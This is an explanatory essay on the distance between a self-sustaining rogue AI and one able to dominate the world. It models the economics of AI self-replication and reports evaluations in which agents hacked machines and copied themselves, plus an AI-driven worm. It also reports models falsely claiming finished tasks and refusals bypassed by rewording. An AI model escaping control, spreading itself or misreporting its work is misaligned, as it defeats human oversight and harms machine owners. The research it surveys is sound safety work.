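# How far a self-sustaining AI is from one that could dominate the world, and which safety mechanisms work in between

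## The two thresholds and why the distance between them matters

A self-sustaining AI obtains enough money or computing power to keep itself running and to start more copies of itself, in a world that humans still control. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage is far enough ahead of everyone else, in technology and other respects, to dominate the world completely. Dominating the world is clearly harder than being self-sustaining, but people disagree about how much harder. The distance from the first self-sustaining AI to the first AI with a decisive strategic advantage is called the gap.

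Researchers call an AI rogue when it has escaped the control of its developer, its owner and every government. If the two thresholds are far apart, a rogue AI would cause an accident or a crime wave, perhaps a terrible one, but people could survive it and prepare better for the next. They may not get that chance if the thresholds are close together, because the first rogue AI could go on to dominate the world.

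### Weights, copies and running costs

A current AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, spend heavily to find those numbers. Whoever has the file can then run the model on suitable hardware, paying only for the chips and electricity it uses (the inference cost). Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models.

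A copy is one loaded set of weights together with the hardware it runs on. One copy can handle many tasks or conversations at once, and each of these is an instance. The distinction matters because "a million AIs" could mean a million copies or far fewer copies running many instances each, and the hardware costs would be very different.

Developers can also shift costs between training a model and running it. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* lists the main methods. Two of them raise the training bill and lower the inference bill for the same performance: training a model for longer than the training budget alone would justify, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Letting a model reason in steps, or sample many answers and keep the best, has the opposite effect. A rogue AI inherits the training without paying for it, so it benefits only when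 costs shift from running to training. A developer that spends more on training to serve its customers cheaply therefore also lowers the income an escaped copy would need.

### The lower threshold

The test for self-sustaining AI is roughly whether the AI can earn enough to cover its running costs. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* gives the simplest version. If a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, costs $1 an hour to rent, the AI must earn at least $1 an hour, continuously and without help. It can spend anything above that on running more copies of itself.

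METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, works with a related idea called autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, break it into four things an AI must do on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
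- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another

METR deliberately left escape from a developer off the list. It wanted a threshold that would still be informative after the weights had leaked or been stolen, when the AI would have nothing to escape from.

ARA is a set of abilities, whereas "self-sustaining" describes an AI's situation. A model could have all four abilities but only ever run in a data centre at its developer's expense. A self-sustaining AI also doesn't have to be rogue, since an owner might willingly let one run a small business in return for the profit.

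### The upper threshold, and who can cross it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes him as defining it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that is enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

That bar is very high, and being the stronger side is not enough to meet it. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger but failed to get the government it wanted. A more extreme example he gives is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have driven off attempts at contact with stone-age tools. These examples are better evidence about states than about AI, because Mateusz is asking whether a country could impose its will without causing morally unacceptable harm, and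 industrial countries have little to gain from North Sentinel anyway. An AI indifferent to casualties would face a lower bar. Mateusz himself allows that an AI might be able to take over or wreck civilisation without being able to reliably secure victory for one side.

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify who the holder is. It could be one AI, or many copies acting together, as when people imagine every copy of a widely used model turning on its users at once. It could also be a state or a company that uses an obedient AI as its instrument. Much of the writing on an AI race between the United States and China is about this last kind of holder, even when it uses other terms, such as "robust military superiority".

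The American research institute RAND has introduced a related concept, decisive economic advantage, for the point at which an early lead in AI compounds through deployment and reinvestment until it becomes lasting dominance. This falls short of Bostrom's threshold, because a country that has permanently fallen behind economically can still refuse the leader's orders.

### A ladder with four rungs

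Two conditions lie between an ordinary AI product and an AI that dominates the world, and they are easy to confuse because both involve an AI that "supports itself".

| Rung | What it has that the rung below lacks | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| An AI whose bills a human pays | (the starting point) | Someone to pay for its computing |
| Self-sustaining AI | Enough income or computing power to cover its inference cost and start more copies | Power stations, chip factories, data centres, someone to trade with or steal from |
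| Self-sufficient AI | Its own physical supply chain, from mines to robots | Nothing |
| AI with a decisive strategic advantage | The power to prevail over all opposition | Possibly labour, but nobody's consent |

A self-sustaining AI depends on the human economy. It rents chips that people made, in buildings that people maintain, and it would stop running if they stopped working. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes the next level up in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She imagines that every human suddenly drops dead and asks whether the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would need robots to repair the power supply, and before long they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. An AI intelligent enough to run all of this would still fail if people had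 never put it in charge of the machines.

An AI population could be partly self-sufficient, still relying on some human labor. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggested one that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who would wear head-mounted cameras and take instructions through earpieces (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee thought the number was more like tens of millions, because people would have to be physically present in many different places, such as at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. They also disagree about when AI will become fully self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years.

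Dominating the world demands more than being self-sustaining, but an AI need not reach the two thresholds in that order. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still relying on humans for physical work, even though they could not kill everyone without dying out themselves. An AI inside a government or a large company could also try to dominate the world before it can sustain itself, while someone else pays for its electricity. An AI population could also be self-sufficient without dominating the world, for example if it were on one continent and faced well-armed rivals on another.

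### Three ways to measure the gap

The two thresholds are separated by capability, resources and time. Capability is how hard a problem the AI can solve and how well it plans, persuades or invents. Resources are the money, chips, machines and people available to it. Time is the interval between crossing the first threshold and crossing the second.

The gaps in capability and resources between the two thresholds can differ greatly in size. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI no cleverer than people could still win if its population and resources came to rival those of human civilisation. On that view, the capability gap may be close to nothing while the resource gap is enormous. By contrast, a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best human minds) hiding on a handful of computers would have trivial resources, but its capability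 may already be enough.

Even the resource measure alone is disputed. *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace, included debate over an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the comparison too strict, because an attacker needs to overcome only the parts of the world that can resist, and can steal as well as produce. Christiano expected a rich but weakly defended firm to have its assets taken by force long before it began seizing other people's.

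He allowed one exception. If some narrow resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became the thing that mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% without having acquired anything new.

The participants also argued about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which some offered as proof that a few hundred men can take an empire of millions. Others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a prominent AI forecaster, answered that an AI would have local allies too, and might resemble an adviser to one side in a human war more than a robot army. He has a point, and it makes an AI's resources harder to count, because they include whatever it can get people to do for it.

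The time an AI needs to get from the first threshold to the second depends on how fast it grows as well as on the size of the gap. If it must multiply its resources by a factor *R*, and they double every *d* months, it needs *d* × log₂ *R* months. A 10,000-fold increase is a little over 13 doublings, which take just over a year at one doubling a month and more than 13 years at one doubling a year. If growth levels off, because the AI exhausts the easy sources of money or the police start investigating, it may never reach the second threshold. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* separates two routes to catastrophe, one through rapid destruction and one through a slow accumulation of power and resources. Only the slow route gives people much chance to respond along the way.

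### Two pictures of a world with rogue AI in it

If the gap is small, an AI that can survive on its own is close to being able to dominate the world. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI went rogue in full view and the players had every server in the world unplugged. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone. The exercise records what the players believed, so it is weak evidence about what would really happen, but the reasoning is clear enough. A capable AI that survives has time to earn money, copy itself and train better successors, so there may be no chance to recover from the first failure.

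In the large-gap view, rogue AIs are weak and stay weak. They survive on freelance work or fraud, and governments and companies learn to deal with them as they did with spam and computer viruses. In the Rogue Replication variant of *AI 2027*, a hypothetical scenario, there are about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, of which 70% are trying to make money and 3% have destructive aims. By mid-2027 in that scenario, terrorists are working on biological weapons, so a large gap doesn't guarantee safety. A commenter on *The bullseye framework* argues for a large gap on the grounds that a single AI would have to outdo the great majority of other agents, human and artificial, to control the world, and specialists usually beat generalists in their own fields. However, an unspecialised AI might still overtake the human specialists, given enough time.

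The rogue AI faces much more opposition in the large-gap picture, where the AIs that might compete with it are still running and mostly work for people. The players in Washington had switched all of those AIs off.

### How the question took shape

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in late 2008, before today's AI systems existed, in a series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools until it can "take over the world". He compared it to the real case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computers, but he lost most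 of his funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights from a large community, and that no small team can supply them all.

Yudkowsky thought AI would break that pattern, because an AI that improves its own design also gets better at making further improvements. In a live debate in 2011, he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this scenario. Hanson granted that it had a small chance of happening and that somebody ought to work on it. But he pointed out that farming, one of the great upheavals in human history, had spread about half by farmers taking over land and half by their neighbours copying them. The basement setting now seems unlikely, given the size of the companies that train frontier models. Whether something small can outgrow everything around it is still a relevant question, because an escaped copy would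 also start out small.

Bostrom's 2014 book named the upper threshold, but the lower one, the point at which an AI can pay for its own operation, got a name only once AI systems could use a computer unaided. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), and Anthropic adopted a variant that gave more weight to hacking and deception. Kinniment and colleagues tested four simple agents on twelve tasks, all easier than ARA, and the agents completed only the easiest. By 2024 people were discussing the two thresholds together and disputing whether ARA marked a point of no return or was just a convenient benchmark.

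The first step in settling that argument is to define both thresholds concretely enough that one could tell whether a given system had crossed them. The distance between them can then be estimated separately for capability, resources and time. The next step is to look for ways an AI could bypass the gap. An AI that gains control from inside a company or a ministry never has to cross it, so even a wide gap would then protect nobody. The last step is to sort the safety mechanisms, which depends on all the earlier steps. Some mechanisms work only while an AI is weak enough for people to find and switch off, and others work only if people get a second chance.

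## Set the lower threshold: what an AI must earn to keep running and copy itself

Whether a population of AI copies grows or dies out depends on four numbers. Each copy earns *r* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour to run. Starting another copy costs *K* dollars, which covers deposits, moving the weights to new machines and the idle time before the new copy finds work. Each hour, a copy has a probability *d* of disappearing, perhaps because a hosting company closes its account or the copy breaks its own software.

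A copy that spends its whole surplus on reproduction puts *r* − *c* dollars an hour towards new copies, so it starts (*r* − *c*)/*K* of them per hour on average. After subtracting the losses, the population's growth rate is

*g* = (*r* − *c*)/*K* − *d*

The population grows if *g* is above zero. An average copy lasts 1/*d* hours, so growth requires 1/*d* to exceed *K*/(*r* − *c*), the number of hours one copy needs to pay for its replacement. An AI could therefore earn more than its GPU rent every hour and still die out, because its copies don't last long enough on average to pay for their replacements.

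In this invented example, a copy runs on 8 GPUs that rent for $2 an hour each, so *c* is $16. It earns $20 an hour, and a new copy costs $500. The $4 hourly surplus pays for a new copy every 125 hours. If nothing ever stops the copies, a larger population that pools its money doubles in about 87 hours, because new copies add their own earnings along the way. The first copy still needs the full 125 hours to buy the second. If copies last 250 hours on average, the doubling time is about 173 hours, and if they last less than 125 hours on average, the population shrinks.

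A small population can also die out through bad luck. If copies last 250 hours on average, and births and losses happen at random, a single copy's line has a one in two chance of dying out, even though the population grows on average. With ten copies at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is about one in a thousand.

The example is very sensitive to the rent. At $2.25 per GPU the surplus halves, and at $2.50 it is gone.

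### What the hardware costs in late 2026

Two dollars an hour is a low price for an Nvidia H100, the industry's workhorse chip. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of completed rentals put the price at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026. At that price, the copy in the example would lose $1.92 an hour. The median advertised price was $3.53, but it comes from different data and isn't directly comparable. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for a company that rents out GPUs, gives a range of about $2 to $12. Some spot capacity rents for less than $2, but the hosting company can take it back when it needs the machines, so a copy that rents it gets a lower *c* and a higher *d*.

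A leading open-weight model can run on eight GPUs only if they are very new. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a popular program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. With Nvidia's B200, the minimum is sixteen.

In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the rental company Hyperstack describes running the model on 32 of the older H100s at a spot price of $64 an hour. At October's transaction price, the same cluster would cost about $88 an hour, or $770,000 a year. Newer chips don't obviously save money. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX recently cut its rate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, to between $10 and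 $12 an hour each. Eight of them would cost $80 to $96 an hour. A realistic *c* for a copy of Kimi K3 is therefore four to six times the $16 in the example.

A copy can earn that money from many jobs at once. Hyperstack's server accepted up to 49 requests at a time, so with all 49 running, each would need to earn $1.31 an hour. But the server's working memory had room for only about 140,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), or fewer than 3,000 for each request. Long jobs need far more than that, so the copy could do only a few of them at once.

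The technical part of *K* looks small by comparison. Hyperstack took about 32 minutes to download the weights and another 11 to start the server, which comes to less than $50 of rent. But Hyperstack was using its own staff and machines. An AI on its own would spend most of *K* finding a host that would take it and customers who would pay it.

### Whether competition removes the margin

A commenter on an online forum has argued that *r* can't stay above *c* for long. If an AI can earn more than its computing costs, a person can start a company that runs the same AI and keep the difference. The company can spend its profits on renting more chips, have the AI help set up new servers, and shut down any instance that malfunctions. As other companies do the same, they push down the price of AI work and push up the price of computing until *r* no longer exceeds *c*. These companies can also start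 earlier than a rogue AI could, because their AI doesn't have to manage without people.

Small AI companies already report a similar problem. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes firms whose computing bills are climbing even though the price of each token has fallen. One of them, Scogo, runs agents around the clock to monitor its customers' systems. It had not priced that computing into its contracts, and its co-founder said it might lose money on them. GPU rents had risen by 20% to 70% in a year, and some firms were signing three-year contracts to protect themselves, which would be difficult for an AI in hiding. These are anecdotes, partly from a company that sells computing, and a start-up can lose money for reasons that wouldn't affect a rogue AI. But these start-ups are struggling to keep *r* above *c* even with bank accounts and lawyers.

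Competition doesn't have to push the margin to zero, though. Over the long run, a company's prices have to cover staff, taxes and shareholders. A rogue AI pays none of these, so it could make a profit at a price where a company only breaks even. But it would get no bulk discount and could hardly take a customer to court.

A lone copy that rents the minimum number of chips would also use them less efficiently. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving Kimi K3 commercially, according to the hosting company Northflank. Part of the reason, according to vLLM, is that on a small cluster the model's weights leave little memory for handling many requests together. A large host can therefore get more work out of each chip and charge less than the lone copy.

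The argument that competition would leave a rogue AI little margin is much stronger for open-weight models than for stolen frontier ones. Anyone can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should fall close to the cost of running it. A frontier developer that keeps its weights secret can charge much more. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guesses that Anthropic's margin on running its Fable model is above 80%, though perhaps lower on the most recent chips it has rented. An 80% margin means customers pay five times the computing cost. An escaped copy of such a model could charge half price and still take in two and a half times what it spends. With the *c* and *K* of the example, it could buy a new copy every 21 hours.

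### Patel's argument that smarter models raise the rent

Patel writes mainly about *c*. He notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while the leading developers' computing power has grown about threefold. If both trends continue, each chip will have to bring in more than three times as much revenue each year as the year before. Developers could raise their margins or use a larger share of their chips to serve customers, but Patel doubts that either would be enough. He concludes that computing would have to become much more expensive.

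He argues that supply can't easily catch up. He breaks the threefold growth into factors of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from switching production lines from chips for other devices to AI chips. The last source starts to run out around the end of 2027, when few lines will be left to switch.

Patel argues that if an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on a single H100, and engineers' pay stayed where it is, that H100 should rent for over $250,000 a year. He puts this at 15 times the spot price, but it comes to about $28.50 an hour, which is closer to ten times the $2.74 that renters were paying in October. At that rate, the copy in the example would pay $228 an hour for its eight GPUs and earn $20.

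Expensive computing also favours the best models over slightly worse ones. If a good model finishes a job in one GPU-hour and a weaker one needs two, the good model saves the customer $2 when a GPU-hour costs $2 and $20 when it costs $20. Its owner can charge almost that much extra. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to two goods of different quality makes the better one relatively cheaper. Patel expects the least valuable uses of AI, such as mass-produced short videos, to disappear because nobody will pay for the chips.

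There are good reasons to doubt the size of the increase. The $250,000 is what the engineer's work would be worth, and the chip's owner would collect all of it only if there were more demand for such engineers than chips to run them on. If millions of AI engineers appeared at once, their pay would probably fall. Patel answers that skilled immigration doesn't generally lower wages in the long run, but he admits that this might not hold for such a large and sudden shock. An AI workforce can also grow much faster than an immigrant one, and it doesn't buy houses or groceries as immigrants do. One reader replied to Patel that the figure could fall to $50,000 once AI agents had taken over the work, though even $50,000 would be about twice October's price.

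Prices in 2026 moved in the direction Patel describes. Chips normally lose value as they age, yet between January and October rents rose by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, an improved H100, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed part of an earlier 40% rise to the popularity of Anthropic's models and of open ones such as Kimi K2.5. This is the mechanism Patel describes, in which better models make the same chips worth more. But rents can also fall, and a tenfold increase remains speculative. The SpaceX discount that Sen reported was 20% to 35%, and SpaceX was also offering H200s for less than the market price.

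Whether a rogue AI earns enough to keep running depends on what other people could do with the same chips. It can keep renting them as long as it gets at least as much value from a GPU-hour as the least productive customer still paying the market price, so it doesn't have to match the best model in the world. If chips are plentiful enough that people use them to make silly videos, a mediocre AI can probably afford some too.

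### Could a rogue AI afford to host Kimi K3?

In a July 2026 forum discussion, one participant expected AIs to spread across the internet and maintain themselves there well before they could improve their own designs. Another was sceptical for what he called mundane economic reasons. He said that hosting Kimi K3 was so expensive and technically demanding that a person could become briefly famous online for managing it, and that the largest models kept getting larger. A rogue AI, he argued, would be bidding for the same chips as everyone else, including criminals and governments with frontier models of their own. He compared its prospects to those of people seeking "passive income with AI", who rarely get rich because everyone else has the same tools.

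The reply was that future models would be far cheaper to run and still able to support themselves. The sceptic said this missed his point, which was that a model's ability to support itself depends on how capable it is relative to its competitors. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could have made a fortune, but a business built on GPT-3 today would lose all its customers to businesses with better models.

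Events have since undermined the technical half of his case. Hyperstack had Kimi K3 answering requests the day after Moonshot published the weights, and its guide explains how others can do the same. The economic half is stronger. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts, as his opponent does, that smaller and cheaper models will soon match today's frontier models. But everyone will be able to run those cheaper models, so the price of the work they do will fall too.

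Suppose that in a year, better models have cut the price of the example copy's work by a fifth, and GPU rents have risen by a fifth. The copy now earns $16 an hour and pays $19.20 in rent. It is as capable as before, but its profit of $4 an hour has become a loss of $3.20. The lower threshold for an AI that rents its hardware therefore rises as frontier models improve.

The AI could respond by switching to a newer open-weight model, which it could download for free. But the new model might not share the AI's aims, and may need more hardware. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the previous version, according to the hosting company Spheron, and it needs at least 32 H100s. The AI could also turn to crime, where it wouldn't compete with law-abiding companies, but it would still compete with human criminals, who can use AI too.

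### Theft removes the rent and shortens the life

The arguments about rent all assume that the AI pays it. If the AI runs on hijacked machines, *c* is zero. In the example, its surplus rises from $4 an hour to $20, and it can fund a new copy in 25 hours instead of 125. It may not need money at all if it can spread by taking over more machines. Its population then grows whenever the average copy captures more than one new set of machines before it is lost, the same condition under which an epidemic grows. A research prototype has already used the GPUs of machines it had hijacked to plan its next attacks, as Clark reported in *Import AI 467*.

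The stolen machines belong to somebody. The owner is losing $16 of computing an hour, sees the slowdown and the electricity bill, and can wipe the disks, so theft raises *d*. If a renting copy lasts 1,000 hours on average, then with the example's numbers, stealing makes the population grow faster only if copies on stolen machines last more than about 30 hours. That isn't very long, and a neglected computer might go unexamined for months.

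Large models are harder to hide. Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3 occupied four servers on the same private network, each with eight GPUs and its own 1.56-terabyte download of the weights. Nearly all owners would notice if someone else were using such a cluster. A small model that fits on a single GPU is much easier to hide but less capable. If Patel is right about rents, idle GPUs will become rarer and their owners will have more reason to watch them.

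An AI that steals money still has to pay rent, but it doesn't have to earn the money. A million dollars would run the example copy for about seven years, or one copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for about sixteen months at October's price. During that time *r* could be zero. A large theft also attracts investigators, who may find many copies at once by following the payments. The formula treats losses as independent, so it understates the risk that one police operation could shut down every copy.

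### How unreliable work raises the cost of a finished job

So far *r* has been a steady income, but customers pay for finished work, and AI agents often fail at long jobs. If an attempt takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c* × *t*/*p* dollars of computing on average, so a job that succeeds one time in four costs four times as much as a single attempt.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that success might decay with the length of a job the way a radioactive substance does. If an agent completes half of all jobs of length *T*, it completes a quarter of jobs twice as long and a sixteenth of jobs four times as long:

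*p* = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Gus Hamilton reanalysed the METR data that Ord had used and found that a falling failure rate fits about as well as a constant one. With a falling rate, the longer an agent has worked on a job without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. The formula is then *p* = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^κ), where κ is 1 for Ord's constant rate, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models in the data, and about 0.37 for people. The two versions differ most on very long jobs, and the data contain few of these.

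The table applies both to the example copy, assuming that *c* is $16, that the copy completes half of all 10-hour jobs, and that it works on one job at a time at human speed. Running several jobs at once would lower every cost, but costs would still rise with job length in the same proportions.

| Length of job | Success, constant failure rate | Computing per hour of finished work | Success, falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) | Computing per hour of finished work |
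|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | $17 | 87% | $18 |
| 10 hours | 50% | $32 | 50% | $32 |
| 20 hours | 25% | $64 | 32% | $49 |
| 40 hours | 6% | $256 | 16% | $100 |

If a customer pays $100 an hour for finished work, a 40-hour job brings in about $6 for every hour the copy runs at the constant failure rate, and $16 at the falling rate, barely enough to cover the rent. The copy earns far more per hour on short jobs, but so does every other AI, and competition is likely to be strongest there.

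Someone also has to check the work for mistakes. A company might pay a person $150 an hour to do this. If checking takes a fifth as long as the job, it adds $30 to each hour of every attempt, almost twice the cost of the computing. A rogue AI could use a second instance of itself as the checker, but two instances of the same model tend to miss the same mistakes. If half of the jobs are done correctly and the checker catches half of the bad ones, a third of the work delivered is wrong, and many customers won't come back.

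Unreliability affects *K* and *d* as well. Finding a host, opening accounts and winning the first customers is itself a long job. If it succeeded only 16% of the time and each failure wasted the full $500, a new copy would cost about $3,100 on average, and the example copy would need 780 hours instead of 125 to pay for one. The AI could save and reuse the steps that worked, so later copies should cost less than the first few. Most mistakes leave a copy running, but losing the password to its only account would shut it down.

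Cheaper chips would reduce *c* but wouldn't solve these other problems. If the copy could complete half of all 20-hour jobs rather than half of all 10-hour ones, a 40-hour job would take about 3 attempts instead of 6 at the falling failure rate, and 4 instead of 16 at the constant rate. The same improvement would make new copies cheaper to set up and less likely to destroy themselves. An AI that loses money on every long job could become self-sustaining after a fairly modest gain in reliability, even if the price of computing stayed the same.

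## Test whether any system has crossed the lower threshold

A full test of whether an AI can sustain itself would give it some money, a set of weights and a rented computer, then no further help. To pass, the AI would have to earn more than it spent on computing, at market prices, for several weeks. It would also have to start new copies that covered their own costs, and keep running while people tried to stop it.

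The test has to run for weeks because a growing population and a shrinking one look much the same at first. Suppose ten copies each make $4 an hour after rent, and a new copy costs $500. If copies last 250 hours on average, there should be about 150 of them after four weeks. If they last only 100 hours, two or three should be left. But after two days the expected numbers are 12 and 9, and chance could easily produce that difference.

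Running this test on the open internet would be reckless, because an AI that passed would be hard to switch off. Researchers have instead run parts of the test separately or used machines they controlled.

### RepliBench and its scores

In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, broke the problem into parts. AISI's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations in four areas:

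- obtaining weights: copying the model's own weights out of a protected system
- obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power that new copies need
- replicating onto computers: installing a working model on new machines
- persistence: keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control

The evaluations contain 86 individual tasks by one of AISI's counts and 65 by another. Where possible, they use simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies. AISI tested seven models and published a breakdown by area for the best five.

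The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. A model gets credit if any one of ten attempts succeeds, so these scores are higher than its success rate on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a score of 50% means a single attempt works about 7% of the time. An AI can try ten times to rent a server, but it may get only one attempt at copying its weights out of a company that is monitoring it.

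The models were good at renting suitable servers and moving cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the evaluation based on the identity checks that financial companies use. They also had trouble setting up copies that would keep running and getting weights past realistic defences. AISI concluded that no model could yet do every part, but that this might change quickly. Some failures may have had little to do with ability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

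In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models were still weakest at the later stages, where they had to install themselves on new machines and stay there, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. These results are now about a year old.

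The 60% is an average score, not the chance that a model could replicate itself. Replication needs every stage to work in turn. If there were four stages and each worked 60% of the time, the whole sequence would work about 13% of the time. An average can also hide a stage that never works. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself.

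AISI concludes that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate. But this holds only for the route AISI had in mind. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its own weights, and an AI that hijacks computers can skip the identity check. Two experiments in 2026 tested this shorter route.

### Copying by breaking into other machines

Palisade Research, a security research group, combined the stages into a single run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a second computer and set up a working model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. In an earlier experiment, a smaller model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but those researchers had given it access to the second computer.

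The table gives some of the results. Qwen is a family of open-weight models.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it tried | Success over all runs, including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
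| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out the refusals gives a better measure of ability, since an AI trying to spread wouldn't refuse. Refusals are also poor protection, because Palisade found that rewording the request could get around them in the Qwen models.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* led with the rise from 6% to 81% in a year. The improvement is real, but 81% is the rate at which Claude installed a Qwen model. Claude can't copy itself this way because it has no access to its own weights. The Qwen model would have to do any further copying, at its own success rate. Palisade also built an online simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the figure seems to require every copy to be as good as Opus. Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

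The results for open-weight models matter more here because those models actually copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In one run, it started on a computer in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, making three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and Palisade ended the run after the third copy.

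Most attempts by open-weight models failed, though, and a high average success rate per step can obscure this. In Palisade's records, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B completed each step it reached 85% of the time on average, but only 19% of the runs got through all nine steps. In laboratory versions of the chain, where the researchers restarted each copy from a saved state, the second and third links succeeded 9% and 6% of the time.

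Even a 6% success rate could be enough for an AI that can keep trying. If an attempt takes an hour, a copy that succeeds 6% of the time makes a new copy about every 17 hours. The number of copies would grow as long as each lasted longer than 17 hours on average. This assumes there are always more machines to attack and that the failures don't alert anyone.

Palisade's experiment can't support either assumption. Palisade told the agent which computer to attack, gave each target a single easy weakness and no layers of defence, and made sure the targets had GPUs big enough for the model. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle in the real world, but they didn't test whether an agent could do it.

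The agents were also told to copy themselves. Air and colleagues tested whether models could do this, not whether they would choose to, and they note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. But a person could give the same instruction to an AI outside a test, and Palisade's agents passed it on to each new copy.

### A worm powered by the machines it captures

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment, led from the University of Toronto. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by patching a few flaws. The worm in this experiment used an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single GPU, to work out how to attack each machine it reached.

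The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. It spread to 20.4 of them on average and took about five days to reach half the network. Only 44% of individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but when one part of the worm failed, others tried again. An unreliable agent can therefore still spread widely if its failures do little to set it back.

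The worm spread to 20.4 machines, but most of them couldn't run a copy of its AI model because the researchers had designated only five of the 33 machines as having GPUs. The others could run the worm's lighter control program, but they had to send prompts to a model running elsewhere.

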